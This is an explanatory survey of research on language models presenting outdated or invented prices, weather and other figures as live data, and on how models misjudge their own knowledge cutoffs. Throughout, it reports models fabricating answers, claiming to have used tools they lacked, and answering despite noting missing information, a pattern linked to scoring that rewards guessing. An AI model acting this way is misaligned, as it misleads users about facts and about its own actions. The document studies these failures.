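# Language models presenting stale or invented figures as live real-time information

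## What happens when a model without live data is asked for a current figure?

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. People ask assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for figures that change from day to day or minute to minute, such as share prices, temperatures, football scores and exchange rates. The model's own knowledge stops at a fixed date. Unless something connects it to newer information, it sometimes gives an old value, or a value that no source ever contained, as though it were current. Researchers often call both errors "hallucination", the field's word for fluent statements that are false or unsupported, although the two arise in different ways.

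### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a language model without live data for a company's current share price. The model consists of weights, billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Software splits the question into tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. No step in that cycle retrieves data from a stock exchange. Unless the conversation supplied a price, any price in the answer comes from the weights, which reflect only text that existed before training ended.

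A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest material in that text. Some developers also publish a reliable knowledge cutoff. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines this as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The two dates can be months apart. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025, but its reliable cutoff is February 2025. This is probably because people keep writing about any given month for years, so little has been written about the last months before a training cutoff by the time it arrives.

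For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026, when its knowledge was already about two months old. The company promises to keep it running until at least September 2027, by which time its knowledge will be more than a year old.

Newer information can still reach a model through the conversation. Developers place a block of text called a system prompt before the user's first message, and it often includes today's date. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models that anyone can download, gives an example. The system prompt states a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and a current date of 28 June 2025, and a second message from the developer describes one function, which returns the weather for a city. When the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes a tool call, a structured request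 that names the function and the city. The surrounding software must then fetch the weather and return it before the model can answer. Without that function, the model would have only its weights and a system prompt whose dates show that its newest training data is a year old.

A developer can also write news directly into the system prompt. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced a passage in which Anthropic tells Claude that US export controls led the company to suspend access to two of its models in June 2026, and that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". This works for a handful of announcements, but nobody can do it by hand for every share price.

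### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a share traded at $200 in August 2025, the month in which the model's training data end, as they do for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sixteen months later, a user asks for the current price. The model might reply that the share is trading at $200, which is a stale figure because it was true in August 2025 but is presented as current. It might instead reply $187.40, an invented figure that appears nowhere in its training data as a price for this share. A third possible reply is that the share stood at about $200 in August 2025 and that the model has no later data. This reply gives the figure's as-of date, the date at which it was true, so the user can judge how useful it is. Finally, the model can abstain and reply that it has no access to current prices. Abstention and a dated old figure work well together in one reply.

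Models hold real prices in their weights, so a stale figure can be accurate for an earlier date. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three models 2,000 questions about the stock market between January 2022 and June 2023, including some about prices, such as what Nvidia closed at on 15 March 2022. An answer within 1% of the true price earned a full point, and one within 3% earned half a point. The models averaged 85% of the available points on the price questions.

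In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023, for the closing level of three American share indices on every trading day from January 1990 to February 2025. Up to the cutoff, its S&P 500 figures were off by an average of 0.61% over 8,488 days. For the 354 trading days after the cutoff, it gave 292 figures, which were off by an average of 16.9%. The researchers counted the other 62 days as withheld answers, though that count includes missing data. After the cutoff, the average error was 13.0% for the Dow Jones and 20.5% for the Nasdaq.

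The average signed error for the S&P 500 was −16.8%, almost the same size as the average miss, so nearly all of the model's figures were too low. Old index levels would produce this pattern in a market that had since risen, although the experiment cannot separate a remembered level from a guess near it. When the researchers put the previous two days' closing levels into the prompt, the average miss fell to 0.64% because the model had recent figures to stay close to, but it still got the direction of the day's move right only 54% of the time.

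Errors for individual stocks could be much larger. For Nvidia, the model gave a price for 8 of the 17 month-ends after its cutoff, and those prices averaged more than five times the real ones. Nvidia split its shares ten for one in June 2024, which cut the price of each share to a tenth, so pre-split prices in the training data may explain part of the error.

A user cannot tell from the wording whether a price such as "$200" or "$187.40" was ever real. Old and invented prices both appear in confident, present-tense sentences, and either can be quoted to the cent. Only an archive of old prices would show the difference. Asking the model how sure it is does not help much. In the experiment by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o also rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and after the cutoff those ratings bore little relation to the size of its errors on the indices.

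Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models for the difference between stale and invented answers. They used names instead of prices because public records list who held a post and when. They asked six small models who coached a team, led a government, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year, and compared the answers with dated lists. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 gave Tuchel, a former coach. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it gave Bilić, who is not on the recorded list of coaches.

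A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations told these two kinds of error apart with an average score of 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Little of that difference reached the output. The layers that push a model towards its answer worked almost the same way in both cases. Measures that use only the output, such as how widely the model spread its probability over possible words, scored between 0.49 and 0.54 at spotting facts that had changed since the cutoff. Of the answers that named a long-departed holder, 31% came with less uncertainty than the typical correct answer. Users see only the finished text, which carries less information than those measures had. The largest of the six models had nine billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much bigger models, or for prices rather than names.

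### How fast a figure goes out of date

How wrong a stale figure is likely to be depends on its age and on how much the quantity moves. Finance has a rule of thumb for this. If a price has a yearly volatility of *s*, meaning that its percentage change over a year has a standard deviation of *s*, then its typical drift after *t* years is about

*s* × √*t*

The square root comes from treating each day's change as independent of the last. The variances of independent changes add up, so the variance after *t* years is *s*²*t* and the standard deviation is *s*√*t*. Rises and falls partly cancel, so a figure four times as old is only about twice as far off.

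With an annual volatility of 30%, the $200 share typically moves about 35% (0.30 × √(16/12)), or $69, in sixteen months. A currency pair with a volatility of 8% typically moves about 9% in the same time.

| Age of the figure | Share, 30% volatility | On a price of $200 | Currency pair, 8% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trading day | 1.9% | $4 | 0.5% |
| 1 month | 8.7% | $17 | 2.3% |
| 6 months | 21% | $42 | 5.7% |
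| 16 months | 35% | $69 | 9.2% |
| 30 months | 47% | $95 | 13% |

"Typical" here means one standard deviation, and the real move is larger about one time in three. The rule ignores any steady trend and fails when a company splits its shares. A stale figure's age should be counted from the day it was true, which may be well before the training cutoff. Tuchel, for example, had left Paris Saint-Germain before the cutoff of the Llama 2 model that named him. A model with data up to August 2025 can likewise repeat a price from 2022.

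Unlike a share price, which can drift over the years, temperature keeps returning to the average for the season. After a week or two, the age of a reading hardly matters, and a remembered temperature gives no information about today beyond what the place and time of year already give.

Even that seasonal knowledge is rough. Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked models without search access for the average July temperature from 1991 to 2020 at 15,395 points on land. The best model, GPT-5, had a typical error (root mean square) of 3.5 °C. Most models had errors between 3 and 6 °C, and errors were much larger in mountains. The current temperature is harder to estimate than this fixed thirty-year average because it also depends on the day's weather and the time of day.

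A football score is an even harder case. Last season's result doesn't approximate tonight's, so no formula can estimate how far off it is.

### Looking the figure up

Giving models a way to look up current figures is a remedy that predates ChatGPT. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a conversational model from Google that could consult a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one dialogue, a user asks for the Ford share price and LaMDA replies that it is $14.24, which was correct at the time because the system had looked it up. In another, it gives the dollar as 8.39 Norwegian kroner and the temperature in San Francisco as 56 °F, each with a link to the site that supplied the figure. The Ford price printed in the paper is now out of date.

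LaMDA first drafted a reply from its weights, then queried tools and corrected the draft in a second stage. In the paper's example, the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search system returns 35, and the final reply gives 35. Google trained the model to do this on 40,000 turns of dialogue in which paid workers had researched and rewritten its claims. Thoppilan and colleagues also considered using larger models or continual retraining to keep up with changing facts, but they doubted that either approach would have enough data and capacity, since users may ask about anything.

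By late 2026, web search is a standard feature of the major chat products. The September 2026 Tom's Guide article *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* assumes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the web. In these apps, the share-price question can trigger a search, and the price in the reply may well be only minutes old, though searching introduces other failures.

Many models still run without any live source. Programmers who reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send it text, can choose whether to include search. A help page from OpenAI tells developers to activate the web search tool when they make the call. A shop's help assistant or a homework app without search can look to its users much like one that has it. Organisations also turn search off. Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that an administrator can disable it, and that a request that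 relies on it may then fail.

People can also download local models and run them on their own machines. Whoever runs gpt-oss has to supply the software that answers its tool calls, and without that software a call for the weather returns no data. In December 2026, the model's stated knowledge cutoff of June 2024 is thirty months old. By the square-root rule, a share with 30% annual volatility typically moves 47% in that time.

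## How often do models invent a live answer, and why?

Published rates of invention run from 1% to more than 90% for models without a live source. Part of that range comes from large differences between models, and part from what researchers count as an invention and how they word the question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, preferred to call a nonexistent tool in two thirds of cases in one experiment, but in another it declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had gone out of date.

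### Calls to tools that do not exist

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests what models do when they may be unable to answer a question. Of its 3,652 questions, 2,178 need real-time information, such as the weather or a share price. Another 534 need a database, and 940 need something else, such as specialised software. Each question comes with four ready-made replies: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and a statement that the model cannot answer. The direct answer always counts as wrong, because a model without the data could only have made it up.

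For 1,295 of the questions, the model has the right tool and all the details it needs, so it should write a tool call. For 1,062, the user has left out a required detail, and the model should ask for it. For the other 1,295, no supplied tool can provide the answer, and the model should say so. In one example, the model can look up student records but the user asks for grades. Of four possible replies, the one the model rated most probable was counted as its choice.

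In 258 cases, the models had no tools available, so a model that preferred a tool call had to invent the tool. Llama 3.1 8B did so 67% of the time, while xLAM 8x22B, a much larger model built for tool use, did so 9% of the time. Size alone does not explain the difference. Llama 3.1 70B still called nonexistent tools 57% of the time, and the Qwen 2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba stayed between 17% and 23% at sizes from half a billion to 72 billion parameters.

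OpenAI does not release the probabilities required for this method, so Ross and colleagues let its models write their own replies and had GPT-4 Turbo sort them into the four types. GPT-4o called a nonexistent tool in 26% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 41% and GPT-4 Turbo in 22%. These rates are very rough because only 18 questions in this smaller test came without tools.

If a model in a working product calls a nonexistent tool, the surrounding software will probably return an error. The call itself does not give the user a false figure, and what the model writes after the error is a separate problem.

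### Direct answers without any data

Direct answers are closer to what a user would recognise as an invented share price. Ross and colleagues published a full breakdown of replies for some of the models they tested, but not for Llama 3.1 8B or the OpenAI models. The table covers the 1,295 questions that the model should have said it could not answer.

| Model | Direct answer | Tool call | Follow-up question | Says it cannot answer |
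|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | 80% | 9% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9% | 35% | 50% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13% | 37% | 46% | 4% |
| xLAM 7B | 19% | 24% | 44% | 13% |

Models directly invented answers much less often than they made unsuitable tool calls, but honest admissions that they could not answer were even rarer. The Qwen models most often responded with a follow-up question requesting a detail that would not help. This does less harm than a made-up price, but it wrongly implies that the model could answer with a little more information.

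These percentages are approximate for live figures because the breakdown mixes real-time questions with others and because another language model wrote the four replies. A model writing its own reply might answer differently. Ross and colleagues checked this with two models of their own and found that, before any training on the new test, overall scores were similar whether the models chose among the ready-made replies or wrote freely.

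### The effect of training models to reason

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' free-form replies contained an invention. Its test, SimpleToolHalluBench, covers 296 tools. For each tool, ChatGPT wrote questions that nobody could answer without it, such as what time it is in Park Forest Village. Human reviewers removed any question that a model could partly answer from memory.

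In the main setting, the model has no tools, but the questions name one for it to use, according to the appendix. One question asks the model to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a restaurant-address tool. Qwen2.5-7B replied that it had used the tool and that the address was "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Such questions probably raise the rate of invention because they presuppose that the tool exists.

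A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the replies. It counted a reply as an invention if the model claimed to have the tool, made up a tool or answered the question directly. The rate therefore combines the direct answers and tool calls that Ross and colleagues kept separate.

As released, Qwen2.5-7B invented something in 34.8% of its replies. Yin and colleagues then trained it on tasks that required tools, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and high-scoring attempts become more likely. The model had to write out its reasoning before acting, and after this training it invented something in 90.2% of its replies. When the researchers repeated the training without the reasoning step, the rate rose only to 41.4%.

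They conclude that the reasoning step is more closely linked to the increase than reinforcement learning in general. The evidence supports this, but the model that reasoned also learned far more. Its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the model that did not reason reached 0.28. Some of the extra invention may therefore come from how much the training changed the model, whether or not reasoning was the cause.

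Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also raised the rate of invention, so it is unlikely that the model had merely learned to call tools at every opportunity. The model still generally followed instructions after the tool training. Its score on a standard instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a separate test of tool use improved.

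### Larger and newer models

Yin and colleagues also compared existing models with versions that reason before they reply. In another setting, they gave each model one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The table shows the percentage of replies in which the model invented something.

| Model | No tool, without reasoning | No tool, with reasoning | Irrelevant tool, without reasoning | Irrelevant tool, with reasoning |
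|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 74.3 | 54.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 5.4 | 36.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1 | 8.8 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7 | 6.1 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 21.3 |

The reasoning version did worse in every pair, but some of the differences are small. Qwen3-8B without tools rose from about 12 invented answers to 16 on 296 questions, which could be chance.

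The newer models invented live answers much less often overall. Without tools, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had rates between 4% and 9%, with or without reasoning, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of Qwen3-8B, started at 34.8%. Size can't explain this, since the non-reasoning Qwen3-4B invented answers less often than DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Changes in training are a more likely reason, although the experiment doesn't identify which changes mattered.

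Even the newer models did badly when they had an irrelevant tool, with rates from 15.5% to 56.8%. This may be partly because the instructions accompanying the tool told the model to call functions if needed. Real products use similar instructions. A shop's help assistant that can look up orders is in a similar position when a customer asks for today's exchange rate.

None of these models dates from 2026, so the study does not show how often the leading models of December 2026 invent answers. Its results for newer models make a low rate plausible when a model has no tools and the request is simple, and less plausible when it has several tools but lacks the one it needs.

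### Plain questions about changing facts

Most people who ask a chatbot for a figure don't mention tools. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes questions of this kind, along with many others that a model should decline to answer. For facts that change with time, the researchers used FreshQA, a set of current-affairs questions whose answers are kept up to date. They compared its versions of 28 October and 18 December 2024, and held that a model should abstain if the correct answer had changed between those dates.

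The rule for abstention is generous. A model passes if it says that it has no up-to-date information, or if it gives an approximate answer, even a stale one, with a clear warning about its training cutoff. It fails only if it answers without any such caveat.

Qwen 2.5 32B passed when the researchers asked for the current Rotten Tomatoes audience score of the latest season of *The Rings of Power*. It said that it had no real-time access and suggested checking the site. OLMo 7B, a small open model, failed when asked which sitting president anywhere had most recently lost a bid for re-election. It named "President Hillary Clinton" and said she had lost to Donald Trump in 2016. Clinton was never president, so the answer was invented rather than outdated.

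On questions with outdated answers, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 95% of the time in the full test and 74% of the time in a smaller sample. The model judged its own replies. As a judge, it agreed with human reviewers on 88% of a set of replies from other models. The rule for choosing the questions also misses some outdated facts. If an answer changed in early 2024 and stayed the same until December, the question counts as answerable, even for a model whose training data ended in 2023.

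The 95% looks hard to reconcile with the same model's results in the other two tests, where it called nonexistent tools 67% of the time and invented something in 62.5% of its replies. The tests' set-ups explain at least some of the difference. Kirichenko and colleagues asked plain questions and accepted answers with caveats, while Yin and colleagues named a tool in the question, and Ross and colleagues used a system prompt that explained how to call tools. Mentioning tools in the prompt seems to encourage this model to act as though it had them.

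The plain questions are closest to what happens when someone asks a basic chatbot for today's temperature. The other two tests are a better guide to assistants that companies build into their own software, where the system prompt often lists tools.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning models abstained less, which supports the results of Yin and colleagues. Across all question types in the test, Qwen 2.5 32B abstained on 71% of the questions it should have declined, while s1.1, a version of the same model with extra training in reasoning, abstained on 43%. The rate was also lower for the reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B, at 46% compared with 66% for the original. The effect is not universal, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

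In 2023, Kang and Liu's *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* tested models on the prices of 70 shares on four dates in 2022. Llama 2's training data covered that period, so it could in principle have remembered these historical prices. The chat version of Llama 2 7B answered every question but never gave the exact price. It got the whole-dollar part right 2.7% of the time, and its average error was more than $6,000, presumably because some answers were wildly wrong.

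GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined to answer any of the same questions. But in the later experiment by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o gave an S&P 500 level for most of the trading days after its cutoff. The questions and prompts were different, so the contrast is weak evidence that OpenAI's models became less cautious. It does show that one good result on share prices is not enough to predict how a company's models will behave on the next test.

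### Why guessing pays

One explanation for these inventions lies in how developers score models. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses with probability *p* of being right earns, on average,

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

When a test gives zero points for both wrong answers and abstentions, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most influential tests are scored this way, so developers who try to improve their scores end up with models that guess.

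The sixteen-month-old price of $200 from the previous section is an example. If the share's percentage change since then follows a normal distribution with no trend, the old price has about a 2.3% chance of being within 1% of the current one. A test that accepts answers within 1% would still give the stale figure an average of about 0.023 points, and zero for "I don't know".

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, the expected score for a guess becomes

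*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is greater than zero only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

The right-hand side is a confidence threshold. A model should answer if its chance of being right is above it and abstain if its chance is below. With a penalty of one point, the threshold is 50%. The next table compares the old share price with an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. Abstaining scores 0 in every row.

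| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Expected score, 2.3% chance | Expected score, 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.95 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.91 | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.77 | −3.00 |

For the old share price, any penalty above about 0.024 points per wrong answer makes abstaining the better choice. Heavier penalties also discourage answers that are more likely right than wrong, so whoever sets the test has to decide how much an error matters.

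The model has to estimate *p* at least roughly, and models often do this poorly, as GPT-4o's confidence ratings showed. The task is easier for live figures because the model doesn't have to assess each remembered price separately. If it recognises that a question asks for a current share price and that it has no live source, it can infer that an exact answer is very unlikely to be right.

The arithmetic shows that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guesses, but the evidence is mixed on whether that reward causes much of the invention in real models. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. The last stage rewards answers that software can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. If this kind of reward encourages guessing, models should abstain less after that stage. Abstention did fall, but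 only from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

The much larger drops in s1.1 and the reasoning version of Llama 3.3 fit the argument better. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers push reasoning models towards definite replies. These two models also differ from their originals in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

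Training examples offer another explanation. Ross and colleagues point out that most public datasets for teaching tool use contain many examples of models calling tools and few or none of models declining because they lack the right one. A model trained on few such refusals is less likely to produce one, whatever the scoring rule.

### Do models register that they need outside data?

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that at least some small models internally distinguish questions that need live information from questions that don't. This is evidence against one possible explanation for invented live answers, that nothing inside a model distinguishes a question about today's weather from one about the capital of France. The researchers gave four open models of between seven and nine billion parameters questions such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo currently plays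 for, as well as questions that a model could answer from memory or from the prompt.

The researchers recorded each model's internal activations after it read a question and before it wrote its reply. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from these activations whether the answer required outside information. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right on 97.3% of 920 new questions, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers described the categories to the model, showed it four examples and asked it to classify the questions in words, it was right on 78.8%.

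The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 1,600 labelled examples while the model saw only four. The probe also relied partly on how the questions were worded. On 77 questions that the researchers designed to mislead about the need for outside information, its accuracy fell to 72.7%, still above the 64.9% scored by the best classifier that used only the text. One such question was about a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests live data, but the question itself supplied the number.

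The experiment is therefore good evidence that small models register, at least roughly, when a question needs outside data. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they reply, and they did not examine larger models or models that reason before answering.

Reasoning models sometimes note that information is missing and then answer anyway. In one example, Kirichenko and colleagues removed essential details from a question about the speed of a sliding ladder and gave it to s1.1. The model noted several times in its reasoning that the ladder's length was missing, but still chose a definite answer from the list of options. The example concerns mathematics, but a model could treat a missing share price the same way.

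Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, changed a model's activations directly. They compared Qwen3-4B's activations on pairs of nearly identical questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that does not exist. The average difference gave them a direction that they could add to or subtract from the activations as the model ran. Adding it in the middle layers made the model abstain more often on questions about fictional things, and subtracting it there made the model abstain less often.

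This shows that internal activations can control abstention as well as reflect it. Itai and colleagues did not test questions about live facts, so it is not yet known whether the signal that Choo and colleagues found is connected to the same control. If it is not, a model could still answer when its activations indicate that it lacks today's price.

### What it costs to make models decline

Adding the abstention direction also made Qwen3-4B decline some questions it could have answered. Other attempts to reduce invented answers have had the same problem, with varying success.

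Yin and colleagues first told the Qwen2.5-7B model whose rate of invention had reached 90.2% not to use tools it had not been given. The rate fell only to 87.5%. They then used preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely. The better reply was an honest refusal when the tool was missing and a proper tool call when it was available.

This reduced the rate to 55.8%, still well above the original model's 34.8%. The trained model's score on the tool-use task fell from 0.45 to 0.34, losing about half of its gain from reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues concluded that current methods cannot reduce invention without making models less useful.

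Ross and colleagues had a better result with an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Preference training reduced its rate of calls to nonexistent tools from 19% to 1.2%. On questions where no supplied tool could help, the share of direct answers fell from 14% to 7%, and that of honest refusals rose from 17% to 66%.

How much the training hurts tool use depends on the test. In the researchers' own test, when the right tool was available, the model chose it for 992 of 1,295 questions, down from 1,261. For 138 of the questions, it said that it could not answer, although it could have. On a separate standard test of tool use, where the model had to write the call itself, its accuracy barely changed, from 62.2% to 62.5%. The researchers' own test probably exaggerates the harm because it offers ready-made refusals worded like the training examples. Ross and colleagues found that this can make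 their trained models look worse than they are.

The kind of training also mattered. When the researchers added the new examples to the model's ordinary fine-tuning, calls to nonexistent tools fell to 7.0%, but accuracy on the standard test dropped to 57.5%. To protect that accuracy, the preference training included extra pairs in which a correct tool call was preferred to a faulty one. Even so, a smaller 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 57.9% to 54.0%.

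Instructions can work better than they did for Yin and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues used a long system prompt that told the model it had no internet access, gave its knowledge cutoff date and asked it to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often on questions they should have declined, with little increase in unnecessary refusals. However, the prompt gave the models much more information than a one-line instruction not to use missing tools, and none of them had gone through the reinforcement learning that pushed Qwen2.5-7B to 90.2%.

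## Does a model know where its own knowledge ends?

Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often by using a long system prompt that included each model's knowledge cutoff. Such a prompt depends on the cutoff date being right. When people ask models for their own cutoff, the answer is often wrong and usually too early.

Four dates can mark the end of a model's knowledge. The published cutoff is the date its developer announces, and the stated cutoff is the date the model gives when asked. The measured cutoff is when its answers about dated events stop being right. The claimed cutoff is the point up to which it says it knows particular facts. For Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, the published and stated cutoffs are both December 2023, but one experiment put the measured cutoff in mid-2021 and the claimed cutoff in early 2023.

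A model's published cutoff date can be ambiguous. In mid-2025, an Anthropic help page said Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended in March 2025, while researchers testing the model that year listed the company's date as January 2025. The earlier date is probably the reliable knowledge cutoff. For a newer model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as both the end of the training data and the reliable knowledge cutoff.

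### How predictable dated text is

The first way to measure a cutoff relies on what models do best, which is predicting text. A model finds a passage easier to predict if its training data contained that passage or something close to it. Researchers express this as perplexity. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th token a probability of *pᵢ*, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ* )

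A model that gave every token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Lower values mean more familiar text.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, applied this to 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles. They collected a version of each article for every month from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's average perplexity on each month's versions. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, meaning the model fits that month's versions best.

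For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, perplexity was lowest around that date, as expected. RedPajama was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its perplexity was unexpectedly lowest on versions from mid-2019. The researchers searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Most of it came from general web crawls, which pick up old copies of articles on other sites, and the deduplication software had missed many of these copies.

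The Wikipedia result concerns the version of a page that a model knows best, which can be much older than the newest version it has seen. This helps explain why models give values much older than their cutoff. If most copies of a page carry an old figure, the model may give that figure. News articles aren't normally rewritten every month, so they better show where a model's knowledge stops. On *New York Times* articles, the perplexity of the Pile-based models rose in early 2020, when their web data ended.

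A related study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024), used compression to compare Meta's first two Llama families. A good predictor can encode text in fewer bits, since a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. The two families compressed text from October 2017 to January 2020 about equally well. On later text, the first family did markedly worse, while Llama 2 held steady until its own cutoff in September 2022.

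Both methods need the probabilities the model assigns to the text, which developers of closed models seldom release in full. The methods also measure how familiar the wording is to the model, but someone who asks for an exchange rate needs the correct rate.

### Questions about dated events

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested models' knowledge of facts directly, which works for any model that can answer a question. They had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event. One question was who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

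Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer, and its scores matched those of two human raters well. To find the knowledge cutoff, the researchers put the scores in date order and ran an algorithm that fits a line made of flat steps. The algorithm penalizes each extra step, so it adds one only where the average score changes enough to outweigh the penalty, and a step down marks a possible cutoff.

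| Model | Published cutoff | Stated cutoff | Measured drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
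| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 | 67% |

Of the 23 tested models with a published cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date and the other six gave the correct month. But nine models, including Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2, gave a date one to nine months after the last measured drop in their knowledge.

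Claude Sonnet 4 gave its training cutoff as April 2024, nine months before the published date. Its answers kept some accuracy until December 2024, when its average score fell from 0.93 to 0.05. Grok-4 was wrong about its cutoff by roughly a year, yet its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77% at about the point where its training data ended. These models seem able to decline questions about events after their cutoff even when they give the wrong date for it. This needn't involve any sense of dates. A model may decline a question about the hotel shooting simply because its weights contain nothing about it. Not all models have this ability. On events after its measured cutoff, gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% of questions and tried to answer the rest, with an average score of 0.19.

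A measured cutoff can be too early if post-training has taught the model to decline questions about events after a certain date. Its score will drop at that date even if it learned about later events. Pęzik and colleagues tracked refusals for this reason, but refusals alone can't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has been trained not to share it.

The early drops are also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that they mark separate stages of training, such as a large first round ending in early 2023 followed by smaller updates. However, eleven models from nine companies had a drop dated 19 or 26 February 2023, and that many companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same fortnight. Shared web data or a change in the difficulty of the questions might explain the coincidence.

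*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) guards against such changes by using the same mix of questions for every month. Its 9,000 multiple-choice finance questions run from January 2023 to September 2026, with 200 a month divided equally among four subjects. Each model answers every question three times.

They also dropped the idea of a single cliff. Their curve starts at a high level of accuracy *H*, leaves it after month *s*, and reaches a low level *L* in month *b*. In month *t* between the two, the fitted accuracy is

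*H* − (*H* − *L*) × (*t* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)

If a model scores 60% until March and 30% from September onwards, its fitted accuracy for June, halfway between, is 45%. The measured cutoff would be September, although the model's accuracy had been falling since March. The researchers recalculated each cutoff on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and found that some models' cutoffs were much more stable than others'.

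### Why models place their cutoff too early

A common explanation is that training data contains little text about the last months before the cutoff. A model that infers its cutoff from the amount of training text about each period would then place it too early. The same shortage probably makes reliable knowledge cutoffs earlier than training cutoffs.

There is good evidence that training data has this shape and that it affects models. Cheng and colleagues found that old versions of Wikipedia outnumbered new ones, and that their models' effective cutoffs followed the dates of most of the text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that the current year implied by a model's text predictions also follows its training data. In two small open models, the implied year moved from 2022 or earlier to 2023 or later when a second stage of training used different data.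 Across 13 models without post-training, the implied year differed from the cutoff by about ten months on average.

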